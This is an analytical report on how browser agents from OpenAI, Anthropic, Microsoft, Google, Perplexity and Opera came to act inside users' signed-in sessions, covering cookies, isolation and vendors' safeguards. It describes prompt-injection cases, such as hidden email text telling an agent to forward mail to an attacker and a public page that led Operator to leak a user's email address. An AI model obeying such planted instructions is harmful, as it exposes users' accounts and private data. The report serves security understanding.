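# From remote sandboxed browsers to AI agents inside users' logged-in browsers

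## How a browser agent comes to hold a user's logins

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages, clicks and types to carry out a user's task, such as booking a table or filing an expense report. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its first one, Operator, in January 2025 and ran it in a browser on its own machines. Later that year, three products put agents into browsers on users' own computers, where the users had already signed in to email, shops and work systems: Comet from the search company Perplexity, Claude for Chrome from the AI developer Anthropic, and OpenAI's browser, Atlas. In 2026 OpenAI closed Atlas and gave ChatGPT a remote browser again. That browser blocked all logins when it was released in July but allowed them within weeks.

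Throughout this history, vendors weighed access to users' accounts against isolation, meaning the separation of the agent's browser from the user's device, accounts or both. Understanding how they did so requires some knowledge of what an agent does on a page and how a website recognises a user.

### One cycle of the agent

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), published when Operator launched, describes the model behind Operator as working in a three-step loop. The software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input. The model reasons about what to do next, based on this screenshot and the earlier ones. Then it clicks, scrolls or types, and the loop repeats with a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete or needs the user, for instance to enter login details.

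*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for confining browser agents, describes an agent as a language model combined with an ordinary program that drives the browser. The program captures the current tab and prompts the model to choose from a fixed set of actions, such as click, scroll or navigate, and to fill in details such as the address or button. The program then executes the chosen action.

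*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a company that makes a browser agent, compares two common ways to present a page to the model. A screenshot keeps the layout, but models often miss small targets, such as the 24-pixel day cells of a calendar. The other method uses text, usually the accessibility tree, a stripped-down outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers. One form field that took more than 100 lines of page code took only two in this outline, each with a reference number, and the model could fill the field by giving the number and the words to type. The outline fails on pages whose developers never labelled the buttons, so Vardanyan's product combines both methods.

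Nothing in this loop deals with identity. The commands also mean little by themselves. Meng and colleagues point out that the same click can open an email or delete it, depending on where it lands. The click takes effect through the request that the browser then sends to the website, which has to determine whose request it is.

### What a session cookie does

HTTP, the protocol that carries those requests, has no built-in way to connect one request with the next. Without some addition, a website that had just checked a password could not tell that the next click came from the same person. MDN's *Session management*, a guide for web developers, explains the usual remedy:

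1. The user signs in, and the website's server generates a session ID, a long random value, and records which user it belongs to.
2. The server sends a copy to the browser, which normally stores it in a small file called a session cookie.
3. The browser attaches the cookie automatically to later requests to that site.
4. The server looks up the ID each time and decides what the request may do.

*Session Management*, an official guideline from the US standards agency NIST, builds on the same idea. A site issues a secret at sign-in, and the session continues because the user's software holds that secret, usually in a cookie. The site checks the password and the second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, at sign-in and afterwards accepts the cookie in their place. NIST accepts this arrangement partly because people who must keep re-entering credentials find workarounds that defeat the purpose.

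The site decides how long a login lasts. MDN describes timeouts that end a session after a period of inactivity, or after a fixed time regardless of activity. Some cookies disappear when the browser closes, but many sites use persistent cookies that survive a restart, which NIST advises against for ordinary session secrets. A browser in daily use can therefore hold live sessions that its owner opened days ago and no longer thinks about.

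One way to misuse such a session is to copy its cookie into another browser. When OpenAI wound down Atlas, its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told workplace administrators to treat cookie and session files as sensitive data. Websites can partly protect against copying by marking a cookie so that scripts on a page cannot read it. NIST also mentions newer techniques in which the browser must prove cryptographically that it holds the secret.

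The other way is to leave the cookie where it is and use the browser. MDN warns that malicious code that cannot read the cookie can still send requests from the user's browser. Those requests carry the session ID, so the site grants them the user's privileges. A browser agent is designed to work from the same position. It needs neither the password nor the contents of the cookie. It clicks, the browser attaches the cookie, and the site responds as it would to the account's owner. Meng and colleagues call this the agent's "ambient authority", a computer security term for power that comes from the surroundings rather than from permission granted for the task. In *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic advertises that the agent works "with your permissions, your logins, and your context".

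A site can limit that authority by requiring the password again before a high-risk step. MDN gives the example of changing the credentials themselves. Each site chooses whether to also require it before making a payment or deleting a mailbox.

Each browser profile has its own cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions, so two profiles on one computer do not share logins. Agents are also limited by profile. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, which connects OpenAI's coding agent to Chrome, works only in the profile where the user installed it. Anthropic recommends that users of its Chrome agent consider a separate profile with no access to sensitive accounts.

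### Prompt injection and the same-origin policy

Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, email or document that an agent mistakes for an instruction and follows. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a user asks for draft replies to some emails, and a hidden line in one of them directs the agent to forward the others to an attacker. Attackers do not need their own website, because such text can also appear in user reviews and embedded third-party content, according to Parker (2025) in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, written for Google's browser security team. Parker calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat facing all browsers with agents.

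The same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, stops code from one website reading another website's data. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* defines an origin as the combination of scheme (HTTP or HTTPS), host name and port. A page can usually display material from a different origin but cannot read it. If a person has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's code cannot read the account balance. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) uses this example to explain why the policy is essential to browser security.

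The same-origin policy restricts websites' code but not the user, who can read a number in one tab and type it into another. An agent often has to do the same, as in Parker's example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that when an agent can read across origins, the protection between them is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

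### Whose machine, and which sessions

How much of a user's life an agent can reach depends less than people often assume on whether its browser runs in the cloud or on the user's computer. It also depends on which signed-in sessions the browser holds, which is a separate matter from where the browser runs.

The machine the browser runs on determines, among other things, whether work continues after the user shuts the laptop, while the browser's sessions determine which accounts the agent can act in. OpenAI kept the machine but changed the sessions when it revised the remote browser in ChatGPT Work, its service for delegated tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* restricted the agent to public pages. It accepted no credentials, and the cookies it saved could not sign it in anywhere. By August, MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reported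 that users could sign in through a special form, although the browser still ran on a separate computer in the cloud and used none of the sessions on the user's device. According to the autumn version of OpenAI's page, the session remains available for later tasks until it expires. The model never sees the password, but it doesn't need to, because the cookie left in the cloud browser is enough to enter the account without a password or second factor, as the technology news site Notebookcheck pointed out.

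Anthropic's desktop app has the opposite combination, a browser that runs on the user's computer but starts without the user's sessions. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, from August 2026, introduced this separate browser. The user can copy logins into it from an everyday browser, site by site. In the August announcement, banking, email and single sign-on sites were excluded unless the user chose to include them. A later help page, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, describes a list on which every site starts selected, with banking, email and sign-in sites labelled and placed at the top so that the user can clear them. The machine and the browser are the same under both defaults, but a user who confirms the list unchanged copies the banking, email and sign-in logins only under the later one.

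With the two matters kept apart, five arrangements cover most of the products.

| Arrangement | Where the browser runs | Sessions the agent can use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud browser without logins | Vendor's machine | None | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser at launch, July 2026 |
| Cloud browser with logins | Vendor's machine | Those the user opens in the cloud browser | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, autumn 2026 |
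| Separate profile on the user's computer | User's machine | Those the user opens in that profile | Built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app |
| User's own browser, logins withheld | User's machine | None of the existing ones, unless the user approves | Logged-out mode in Atlas, which OpenAI scheduled to end in August 2026 |
| User's own browser, existing logins | User's machine | Those already open in the profile | Claude in Chrome |

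According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser keeps its own state and does not use the user's Chrome profile, though the user can sign in to sites inside it. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* says that Atlas's logged-out agent used no pre-existing cookies, and presents this as a way to reduce the risk of an attacker reaching the user's data or acting on signed-in sites.

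The rows don't form a scale from safe to dangerous, because a separate profile signed in to twenty accounts may expose more than a daily browser signed in to two. Operator sits lower in the table than its reputation suggests. It ran on OpenAI's machines, but users could take control of the remote browser and sign in, so it belongs with the cloud browsers that have logins.

### Four explanations for the vendors' choices

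At least four explanations could account for why vendors brought agents to the sessions people already had, and why OpenAI then partly reversed that move.

1. Vendors valued access above isolation. Some services offer a connector, a direct link to an assistant that needs no web page, but many do not. Anthropic names internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as things its Chrome agent can reach through the user's existing logins. On this account vendors saw the danger and accepted it as the price of a useful product. Their documents should then describe the risk at the same time as they widen access.

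2. Vendors came to think their defences good enough. When Anthropic opened its Chrome pilot to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, it said that some vulnerabilities remained to be fixed before general release. A year later it wrote that its defences "give us the confidence" to make the product generally available. If this is what moved vendors, access should widen after measured resistance to attacks improves, and should stay narrow where it has not.

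3. Competition and distribution drove them. The trade press saw it in these terms from early on: eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* presented the pilot as a cautious step into "AI browser wars" and reported the view that Google and Microsoft had an advantage through their wider set of products. By December 2025, according to Engadget's *Claude's Chrome plugin is now available to all paid users*, Anthropic had extended the agent from its $200-a-month subscribers to everyone on a paid plan. Here one would look for releases that bunch around rivals' releases, and for products that close because too few people adopted them, whatever the security tests showed.

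4. Isolation of the machine had protected less than it seemed. On the day Operator came out, Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, advised users to start a fresh session for every task, so that the agent would not still have access to sites they had used through it before. Meng and colleagues later analysed an attack in which text on a public software-project page led Operator to leak the user's private email address from a signed-in account on another site. If cases like this are typical, the move onto users' own computers gave up less protection than the change of machine suggests.

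These explanations can all be true, and a vendor may have had different reasons at different times. They need different evidence. The first three concern what companies wanted or believed. A company's announcement shows only the reason it was willing to publish, so it has to be checked against release dates, usage figures and test results. The fourth concerns what the remote machine actually prevented. Security analysis can establish that without evidence of what the vendors thought, but it can't establish whether they had noticed.

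## OpenAI's products, from Operator to three separate browsers

Between January 2025 and the autumn of 2026, OpenAI offered all five arrangements described above, some of them at the same time. Its launch posts, help pages and system cards (a developer's reports on a model's tests and safeguards) show when the company changed which machine an agent ran on and which logins it used. Outside users fill some of the gaps in this record.

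### Operator's logins outlasted the task

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Each subscriber got a copy of Chrome running on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI trained the model to hand over control when a task called for a password, payment details or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to tell people from programs. The user then typed directly into the remote browser. In its launch post, OpenAI promised that Operator would not collect or screenshot what the user entered during this "takeover mode".

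Takeover kept the password from the model but left the remote browser signed in. The launch post doesn't specify how long a session lasted, but it describes a privacy setting that deletes all browsing data and logs the user out of every site in one click. That setting would have little use if OpenAI wiped the browser after every task, so logins probably persisted between tasks, and Operator could have acted in an account during tasks other than the one for which the user had signed in.

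A few weeks after the launch, Willison (2025) wrote that Operator kept cookies between sessions by default, and that users could erase them but could easily forget to. He was discussing the email-address leak mentioned earlier, a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that relied on an existing login to the discussion site Hacker News. Operator could therefore act inside users' accounts, including during tasks for which they had given no thought to logins.

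Operator lacked the logins that a person builds up through ordinary browsing. Users had to add each account by hand, and *OpenAI's Operator System Card (2025)*, published on launch day, leaves little doubt that the company expected them to. Its illustrations show the agent in a Gmail inbox, where it has drafted a message asking for a password reset in one example and selected a batch of notifications to delete in another. OpenAI also ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected, such as purchases and email management. With no attacker involved, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication.

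OpenAI responded by limiting what the agent could do in an account more than which accounts the user could open:

- It trained Operator to ask before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Across 607 test tasks, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it, and OpenAI estimated that such confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.
- It trained the model to refuse certain high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions. The refusal rate on an artificial test set was 94%.
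- On email services and other sensitive sites, a "watch mode" paused the work whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

Watch mode would have made little sense for a browser that never held a signed-in mailbox.

In March 2025, OpenAI let selected developers build the model behind Operator into their own software. In an addition to the system card, OpenAI warned that prompt injection could do more damage in this software, because developers might let the model control a computer's operating system as well as a browser. It recommended isolated environments, such as virtual machines. In May, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was replacing Operator's original model, based on GPT-4o, with one based on its reasoning model o3, but the agent still worked in its own browser.

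### ChatGPT agent added tools and users

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT on 17 July 2025. According to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025), the new agent had its own virtual computer, with a visual browser like Operator's, a faster text-only browser and a terminal for running code. It could also read data from services such as Gmail through connectors.

At launch, a connector let the agent summarise an inbox or find a free hour in a calendar, but not take action on those sites. For that, the agent needed a signed-in browser session, so it had to ask the user to take over the browser and log in.

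This time OpenAI specified how long sessions lasted, saying that cookies persisted according to each website's policy unless the user cleared them. The company said this made repeat visits more efficient. The product's help page, *OpenAI's ChatGPT agent*, compared this to a regular browser and advised users to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. Users could also schedule a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. With a stored login, they would not have to sign in again each time, at least until the website ended the session.

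OpenAI acknowledged that the agent's overall risk was higher than Operator's, because it had more tools and would reach more people. Pro, Plus and Team subscribers got access first, with 400 messages a month for Pro users and 40 for the others. Enterprise customers and educational institutions followed on 8 August, according to OpenAI's release notes. Enterprise administrators had to switch the agent on for their staff.

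*OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent System Card (2025)* describes the precautions OpenAI took for this wider release. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI also restricted the terminal's network access and disabled ChatGPT's memory in the agent so that an attacker could not extract remembered details.

In OpenAI's tests, the agent always asked for confirmation before completing a financial transaction. Across all the cases where it should have asked, it did so 91% of the time, about the same as Operator. OpenAI noted that flaws in the test made the 91% figure too low. On high-stakes financial tasks that the agent was supposed to refuse, such as transfers between accounts, it refused 89% of the time, compared with 92% for Operator's original model and 98% for its o3-based one. By OpenAI's own measure,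 this safeguard had become weaker as the company offered signed-in browsing to more people.

### Atlas put the agent among the user's own logins

OpenAI released Atlas, a complete web browser for everyday use, on 21 October 2025. It launched on macOS for free and paying users, with agent mode in preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. *OpenAI's Introducing ChatGPT Atlas (2025)* invited people to let ChatGPT act "right in your own browser". Its examples included filling a grocery cart from a recipe and reading through a team's past documents.

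The change in how the agent gained access to accounts mattered more than the change of machine. Operator users signed in to a site so that the agent could use it, whereas the agent in Atlas could use sites that people had already signed in to for their own purposes. OpenAI's help page describes agent mode as working in the user's current browsing session and on sites where the user is already signed in. OpenAI also offered an optional logged-out mode.

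At launch, Atlas users could import bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their old browser. The release notes, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas*, first mention importing cookies on 15 January 2026, when OpenAI added a "Site Data" import from Chrome. Before then, people who switched to Atlas apparently had to sign in to each site again, though the browser could fill in saved passwords. The agent could not sign in for them, because OpenAI had barred it from using saved passwords and autofill data. After the January update, users could move live sessions from Chrome to Atlas, and the agent could use those sessions without anyone signing in again.

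OpenAI also barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions, and accessing other apps or the computer's files. The company's March warning about models that control an operating system therefore did not apply directly to Atlas. On certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI still warned users that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data from signed-in sites, and that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

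Later updates separated accounts but also encouraged heavier use of them. A week after launch, OpenAI gave the agent a clipboard separate from the user's. In December it added multiple profiles so that people could keep work and personal logins apart. In February 2026 it made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs, such as extracting action items from hundreds of emails. The agent does that work inside a private account, where a hostile message could also reach it.

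### One browser becomes three

OpenAI's plan to fold Atlas into a single desktop "superapp" became public in March 2026. The app would combine ChatGPT, the browser and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), which drew on the Wall Street Journal. TechSpot reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications division, had confirmed the plan on X.

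Codex already had two parts of Atlas's eventual replacement before OpenAI announced that Atlas would close. Documentation from June 2026 for the Codex Chrome extension recommended Chrome for sites that needed users' signed-in accounts, such as LinkedIn, Salesforce, Gmail and internal company tools. It recommended the Codex app's built-in browser, which did not use the Chrome profile, for public pages and websites under development.

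Chrome's installation prompt for the extension could include permission to read and change data on all websites, and to read browsing history from all of the user's signed-in devices. By default, Codex also required approval before each new website. So while Atlas was still running, OpenAI also had an agent that people could use in their existing Chrome profiles, without changing browsers.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that the company released ChatGPT Work and its new desktop app at the same time. OpenAI's James Sun credited the new features to lessons from Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser". OpenAI has since added a note to the Atlas launch post saying the product is deprecated.

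The closure notice was unclear about what would happen to users' logins. In one answer, OpenAI said Atlas would provide ways to export cookies "where available". In another, it said cookies and active sessions could not be imported into another browser. In a third, it suggested that Chrome might accept them if the user had a supported import method. Users following this advice had to expect to sign in again elsewhere.

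OpenAI directed former Atlas users to its desktop app and to an extension or sidebar for Chrome. With the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, this made three places where an agent could browse:

- The built-in browser runs inside the desktop app on macOS and Windows. People can sign in to websites there and use autofill, a password manager and extensions.
- The Chrome extension works in the user's everyday profile, including its open tabs and other extensions.
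- The cloud browser runs on OpenAI's machines and can continue after the user closes the computer.

The built-in browser separated the agent from the logins in the user's Chrome profile, but it allowed things that Atlas's agent could not do. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can start downloads in it and "may ask" before saving a file. Users can also easily give up the separation, because when a website requires a login, ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome if the extension can use a session that is already open there. OpenAI had closed Atlas, but it still offered the agent access to people's everyday logins.

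### The cloud browser's reversal on sign-in

OpenAI's remote browser changed most between July and the end of August 2026. Two versions of the same help page, one from mid-July and one from the autumn, record the change.

| | July 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | Public pages only | Supported public and signed-in sites |
| When a site requires a login | The task stops | The task pauses while the user signs in through a form |
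| Saved cookies | Cannot sign the agent in | Can keep the agent signed in for later tasks |
| Payments | Not supported | Possible on some sites after the user confirms |
| Control by the user | No takeover option described | User can take over from a phone or computer |
| Typical tasks | Find an item in stock, request quotes through public forms | Compare plans in a utility account, update accounting records |

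OpenAI's July restriction covered autofill and password managers as well as passwords, so the user could not get the agent past a sign-in page. If the agent reached a page that needed a login, it could return the page to the user, who could finish the job elsewhere. Unlike Operator, the July version could not hold a session in which the agent acted as the user.

The agent could not sign in to accounts through the cloud browser, but private account data could still reach the browser through a connector. In OpenAI's example of tracking a package, the connector read the details from the user's email account, and the cloud browser used them on a tracking page that required no login.

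The July page uses the words "at launch" four times to qualify its restrictions, twice in statements about saved cookies. OpenAI evidently wanted readers to understand that the rules might change, and they soon did. According to a hands-on MacStories report of 26 August, OpenAI introduced sign-in the day before, less than seven weeks after announcing ChatGPT Work. Notebookcheck's report, also from 26 August, quotes a sentence about the sign-in form that appears in the autumn version of the page, so at least that part of the new wording was in place from the start.

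For a short period, OpenAI may have offered no remote browser that could log in. A version of the ChatGPT agent help page from about 14 August opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available and sends users to the cloud browser, which did not yet accept credentials. If the notice took effect when OpenAI posted it, the gap lasted at least about eleven days. People who needed an agent in their accounts could still use the built-in browser or the Chrome extension, but both ran on their own computers.

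Like Operator, the version that arrived in late August used a browser on OpenAI's machines, let users sign in to selected accounts, and kept sessions active after the task ended. Operator's users signed in by taking control of the remote browser and typing their credentials into the website. Cloud browser users normally enter them in a secure form instead, after a second model has checked the request for signs of phishing. They can still take control when the agent gets stuck.

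OpenAI also changed the uses it suggested for the product. In July its examples involved restaurant tables, flights and shop stock, which anyone can look up. In the autumn, it added reconciling invoices and updating records in a user's accounting software. This work requires standing access to a company's books, and a mistake there could be harder to notice than a wrong flight time. OpenAI designed the agent to ask the user before taking actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial commitment, and by default it also asks before visiting a new website.

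Signing in does not guarantee that the cloud browser can use a site. OpenAI warns that some sites restrict automated visitors and may block the cloud browser even if they work normally in the user's own browser. In that case, OpenAI tells users to try another site or open the page themselves.

### Dots

In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can start work without waiting for a request. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reported that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI limited them to higher-priced plans until 2 December, when it opened them to $20-a-month subscribers. Its help centre has answers on what a dot can access and when it needs the user's approval.

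A dot gets its access from accounts the user connects, but this does not establish where its browser runs. A connector needs no browser, and a login could be stored in a cloud browser or in a profile on the user's computer. Dots are therefore not evidence that OpenAI moved back to the cloud or returned to the user's own browser. They do show that, within weeks of allowing logins in the cloud browser, OpenAI was extending account access to agents that act on their own initiative.

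### The record by date

| Date | Product | Machine | Logins the agent could use | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI's | Those the user opened by taking over | Cookies kept between sessions |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's | Those the user opened by taking over, plus connectors | Cookies kept as each site allowed |
| 21 October 2025 | Atlas agent mode | User's | Those already open in Atlas | User's current session, with logged-out mode as an option |
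| By June 2026 | Codex Chrome extension | User's | Those already open in the Chrome profile | Approval for each new website |
| July 2026 | Built-in browser | User's | Those the user opens in the app | Separate profile, approval for each new website |
| July 2026 | Cloud browser | OpenAI's | None | Task stops at sign-in |
| 25 August 2026 | Cloud browser with sign-in | OpenAI's | Those the user opens through the form | Session kept, approval for each new website (autumn version) |
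| September 2026 | Dots | Not established | Those the user connects | Not established |

Only one product in the table ruled out browser logins altogether, and that restriction lasted less than seven weeks. OpenAI's other remote browsers let people sign in and kept their sessions. Atlas gave the agent access to accounts that people had signed in to for their own browsing, but the agent could already act inside accounts in January 2025.

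These documents are good evidence of what OpenAI permitted on a given date, but weaker evidence of how the agents behaved, because phrases such as "is designed to ask" describe an intention. They also do not show how many accounts people connected. Some are partly out of date. The August help page has a notice that ChatGPT agent is no longer available, but the text below it still says agent mode is "currently available" on five plans.

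The help pages also don't explain why OpenAI blocked logins in July and accepted them in August. Their repeated use of "at launch" is consistent with three possible explanations. OpenAI may have held sign-in back until it had tested its defences, released ChatGPT Work before the sign-in form was ready, or wanted to watch the browser on simple tasks first.

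## Where other vendors ran their agents

OpenAI first ran its agent on its own machines, with Operator, and later in users' browsers, with Atlas. Other vendors only partly followed this sequence. Anthropic and Microsoft also moved from isolated browsers towards people's existing logins. Perplexity and the browser maker Opera put their agents in the user's browser from the start. Google began inside Chrome in 2024, moved its agent to the cloud in 2025, and put another agent into Chrome in 2026 while keeping a remote browser.

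### Perplexity and Opera started with local agents

Perplexity released Comet for Windows and macOS on 9 July 2025, at first only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. By October anyone could download it for free. Like Atlas, which came out more than three months later, Comet is a complete browser. Its agent works in the browser where the user reads mail and shops, and Vardanyan lists sorting email among its uses.

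*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of agents on the market, rated Perplexity's Comet at the highest level of autonomy it recorded. Comet worked on its own after the user set a task, whereas ChatGPT agent stopped for approval before sensitive operations. The survey found no published safety tests of Comet and no documented containment beyond measures against prompt injection. Perplexity may have had protections that it didn't describe, but customers couldn't judge them.

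Opera announced an agent browser, Neon, on 28 May 2025. That July, only people invited from a waiting list could use the early version, according to TestingCatalog's *Opera Neon promises seamless form-filling and shopping via AI*. When Neon shipped, Opera said that the browser's agent, Neon Do, works in a session "where you're already logged in".

Opera (2025) presented Neon as safer than agents that relied on "cloud-based virtual machines with your credentials", because Neon kept history, logins and cookies on the user's PC. The designs do differ in where they keep cookies, but a deceived agent can misuse an account without moving its cookie.

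Opera did use a virtual machine in the cloud for a second tool, Neon Make, which builds things such as web pages. Opera therefore isolated the tool that produced code and left the one with the logins on the user's computer. The AI Agent Index's entry *Opera Neon* also records that Opera blocked its agents from high-risk pages such as banking sites. It lists no safety evaluations by Opera or anyone else.

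For some of these products, there is independent evidence of where the agent ran. A browser reveals details of its computer to the websites it visits, and *FP-Agent* (2026) compared those details across several agents. On a Mac, the agents in Comet, Claude and Atlas all reported the Mac's screen resolution and eight processor cores. The paper treated these three as local agents, which leaves ChatGPT agent and Manus, a general-purpose agent, in the cloud group.

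A "local" agent uses a browser on the user's device, but its model may run elsewhere. 9to5Google (2026) reported that when Google's agent works in Chrome, the clicks happen on the user's device but the model that chooses them runs in the cloud. The user's cookies can therefore stay on the device while the contents of the page go to the vendor.

### Anthropic and Microsoft moved towards existing logins

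In October 2024 Anthropic released its first tool of this kind, computer use, which let developers have its model Claude operate a desktop and a browser. Anthropic's sample version ran in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and browser. It contained no logins unless a developer added them.

Anthropic gave up that separation with Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome. The pilot opened on 26 August 2025 to 1,000 subscribers on the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). They installed a Chrome extension that let Claude act in the accounts they were logged in to.

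Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* asked for testers for the pilot whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and advised them to start with sites they trusted. Anthropic also blocked Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated content. By default, the agent asked the user before buying or publishing anything or sharing personal data. The extension became generally available in August 2026. That month, Anthropic also added the separate browser to its desktop app, so customers could choose between their everyday browser and a separate profile.

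Microsoft sold different agents to consumers and to businesses. It announced its consumer agent, Copilot Actions, in April 2025, with a list of partners that Tech Brew (2025) described as heavy on travel sites. In June, it opened the feature to US subscribers on Copilot Pro, a paid consumer plan (Microsoft, 2025). The agent used its own copy of the Edge browser in a virtual machine. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Actions*, it could not reach passwords or personal information saved in the user's local browser. Users could take control of the remote browser, and Microsoft told them to watch closely when a task involved signing in to a website. The agent therefore ran in a cloud browser that could hold logins, much like Operator.

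On 6 October 2025, Windows Latest's *Microsoft Edge Copilot takeover* (2025) reported that Microsoft was testing a switch to give Copilot access to the user's Edge profile. Microsoft released a version of the agent inside Edge as a free, limited US preview on 23 October, two days after OpenAI released Atlas. Microsoft's *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) suggested, among other tasks, having Copilot go through the user's inbox and unsubscribe from shopping newsletters, which the agent could hardly do without a signed-in mailbox.

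The feature is now called Browse with Copilot. Microsoft's help page, *Browse with Copilot*, explains that Copilot can access cookies, so it is automatically signed in wherever the user is. Copilot does not get access to saved passwords, autofill data or the wallet. Users who don't want to share their sessions have to delete all their cookies first or start with a new browser profile.

Microsoft kept the consumer cloud version when it added the local one. It later offered the cloud version, under the name Copilot Web Actions, to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers worldwide, except in the European Economic Area. Microsoft introduced another product in *Copilot Tasks*, which works in the background with "its own computer and browser". The company released that product to a small group first.

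The business products come closer to a straight replacement. An earlier tool, Researcher with Computer Use, ran each session in a virtual machine cut off from the company network and the employee's device, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft brings autonomous AI agents to 365 Copilot*. Microsoft ended it on 1 July 2026 and moved computer use to Copilot Cowork, its agent for office work. itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces the company's notice.

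Cowork browses in the employee's own Edge, with the employee's existing sign-ins. *Copilot Cowork browser use* (futurework.blog, 2026) reports that, in tests that August, Cowork opened a hidden tab and built a software agent in one of Microsoft's web tools. It did not succeed on every attempt, and once it failed to find the right data source. The post also reports that Cowork could not browse during scheduled tasks, because it needs the user's Edge session to be active. For those tasks, it does the steps that require no browser and then tells the user which step needs Edge.

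Cowork can't browse until an administrator enables the feature for the organisation. The organisation's sign-in and data-handling policies then apply to the agent as they do to the employee. Microsoft had also announced agentic browsing in Edge for Business on 20 May 2026, again as a limited preview (*New in Edge for Business*, 2026).

### Google moved out of the browser and back

Google fits the shift from remote browsers to users' own browsers least well, because its first agent already ran in the user's browser. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, presented Project Mariner in December 2024 as a research prototype that worked through an experimental Chrome extension. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Hassabis (2024) wrote that it could type, scroll or click only in the active tab and that it asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

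Hassabis doesn't discuss logins, but an extension in a tester's own Chrome would normally have worked with whatever accounts were logged in on the tab. The post also warns of malicious instructions hidden in emails. Google let only trusted testers use Mariner, which Albergotti (2024), writing for the news site Semafor, attributed to the company's caution about releasing products.

In May 2025 Google moved Mariner to virtual machines in the cloud and offered it to US subscribers on AI Ultra, its top plan. The new version could work on up to ten tasks at once. ITdaily's *Google Rolls out Project Mariner* explained that people could now keep using their computers while the agent worked. The earlier version had got in the user's way because it was confined to the active tab. Giving the agent its own browsers also separated it from the user's everyday sessions, but this may have been a side effect.

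Google kept the Chrome extension but gave it a smaller role. Users could record themselves doing a task in Chrome, and Mariner would learn the steps and repeat them on a virtual machine, according to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*. When a site required a password or payment details, the agent could pause and have the user take over. Google expected people to sign in to private accounts this way. The examples in Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* include finding a furniture order in an email inbox and a family recipe in Google Drive.

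Google discontinued Mariner in early May 2026. The company had moved staff off the project by March, according to Wired reporting cited in Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026), and was moving most of the features into its developer service and a product called Gemini Agent.

Gemini Agent also uses a remote browser, and it keeps sign-in cookies for later sessions "for convenience", according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. Google sometimes deletes these cookies, and the user then has to sign in again. Google also warns that if a user disconnects Gmail from Gemini but asks the agent to use Gmail in the remote browser, the agent may still do so. Turning off a connector therefore doesn't block access to the account through its website.

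Google had returned to running an agent in the user's browser before Mariner closed. On 28 January 2026 it launched auto browse, an agent inside desktop Chrome, for US subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans. Google's *The new era of browsing* mentions testers who used it to file expense reports and check whether they had paid their bills.

Auto browse can reach the same sites as the user, "including sites you're signed into", according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. This access comes with the feature, but using saved passwords requires separate permission. If the user agrees, Google Password Manager signs the agent in to a site without revealing the password to it. Users can later remove individual sites from the list of those where Gemini may sign in.

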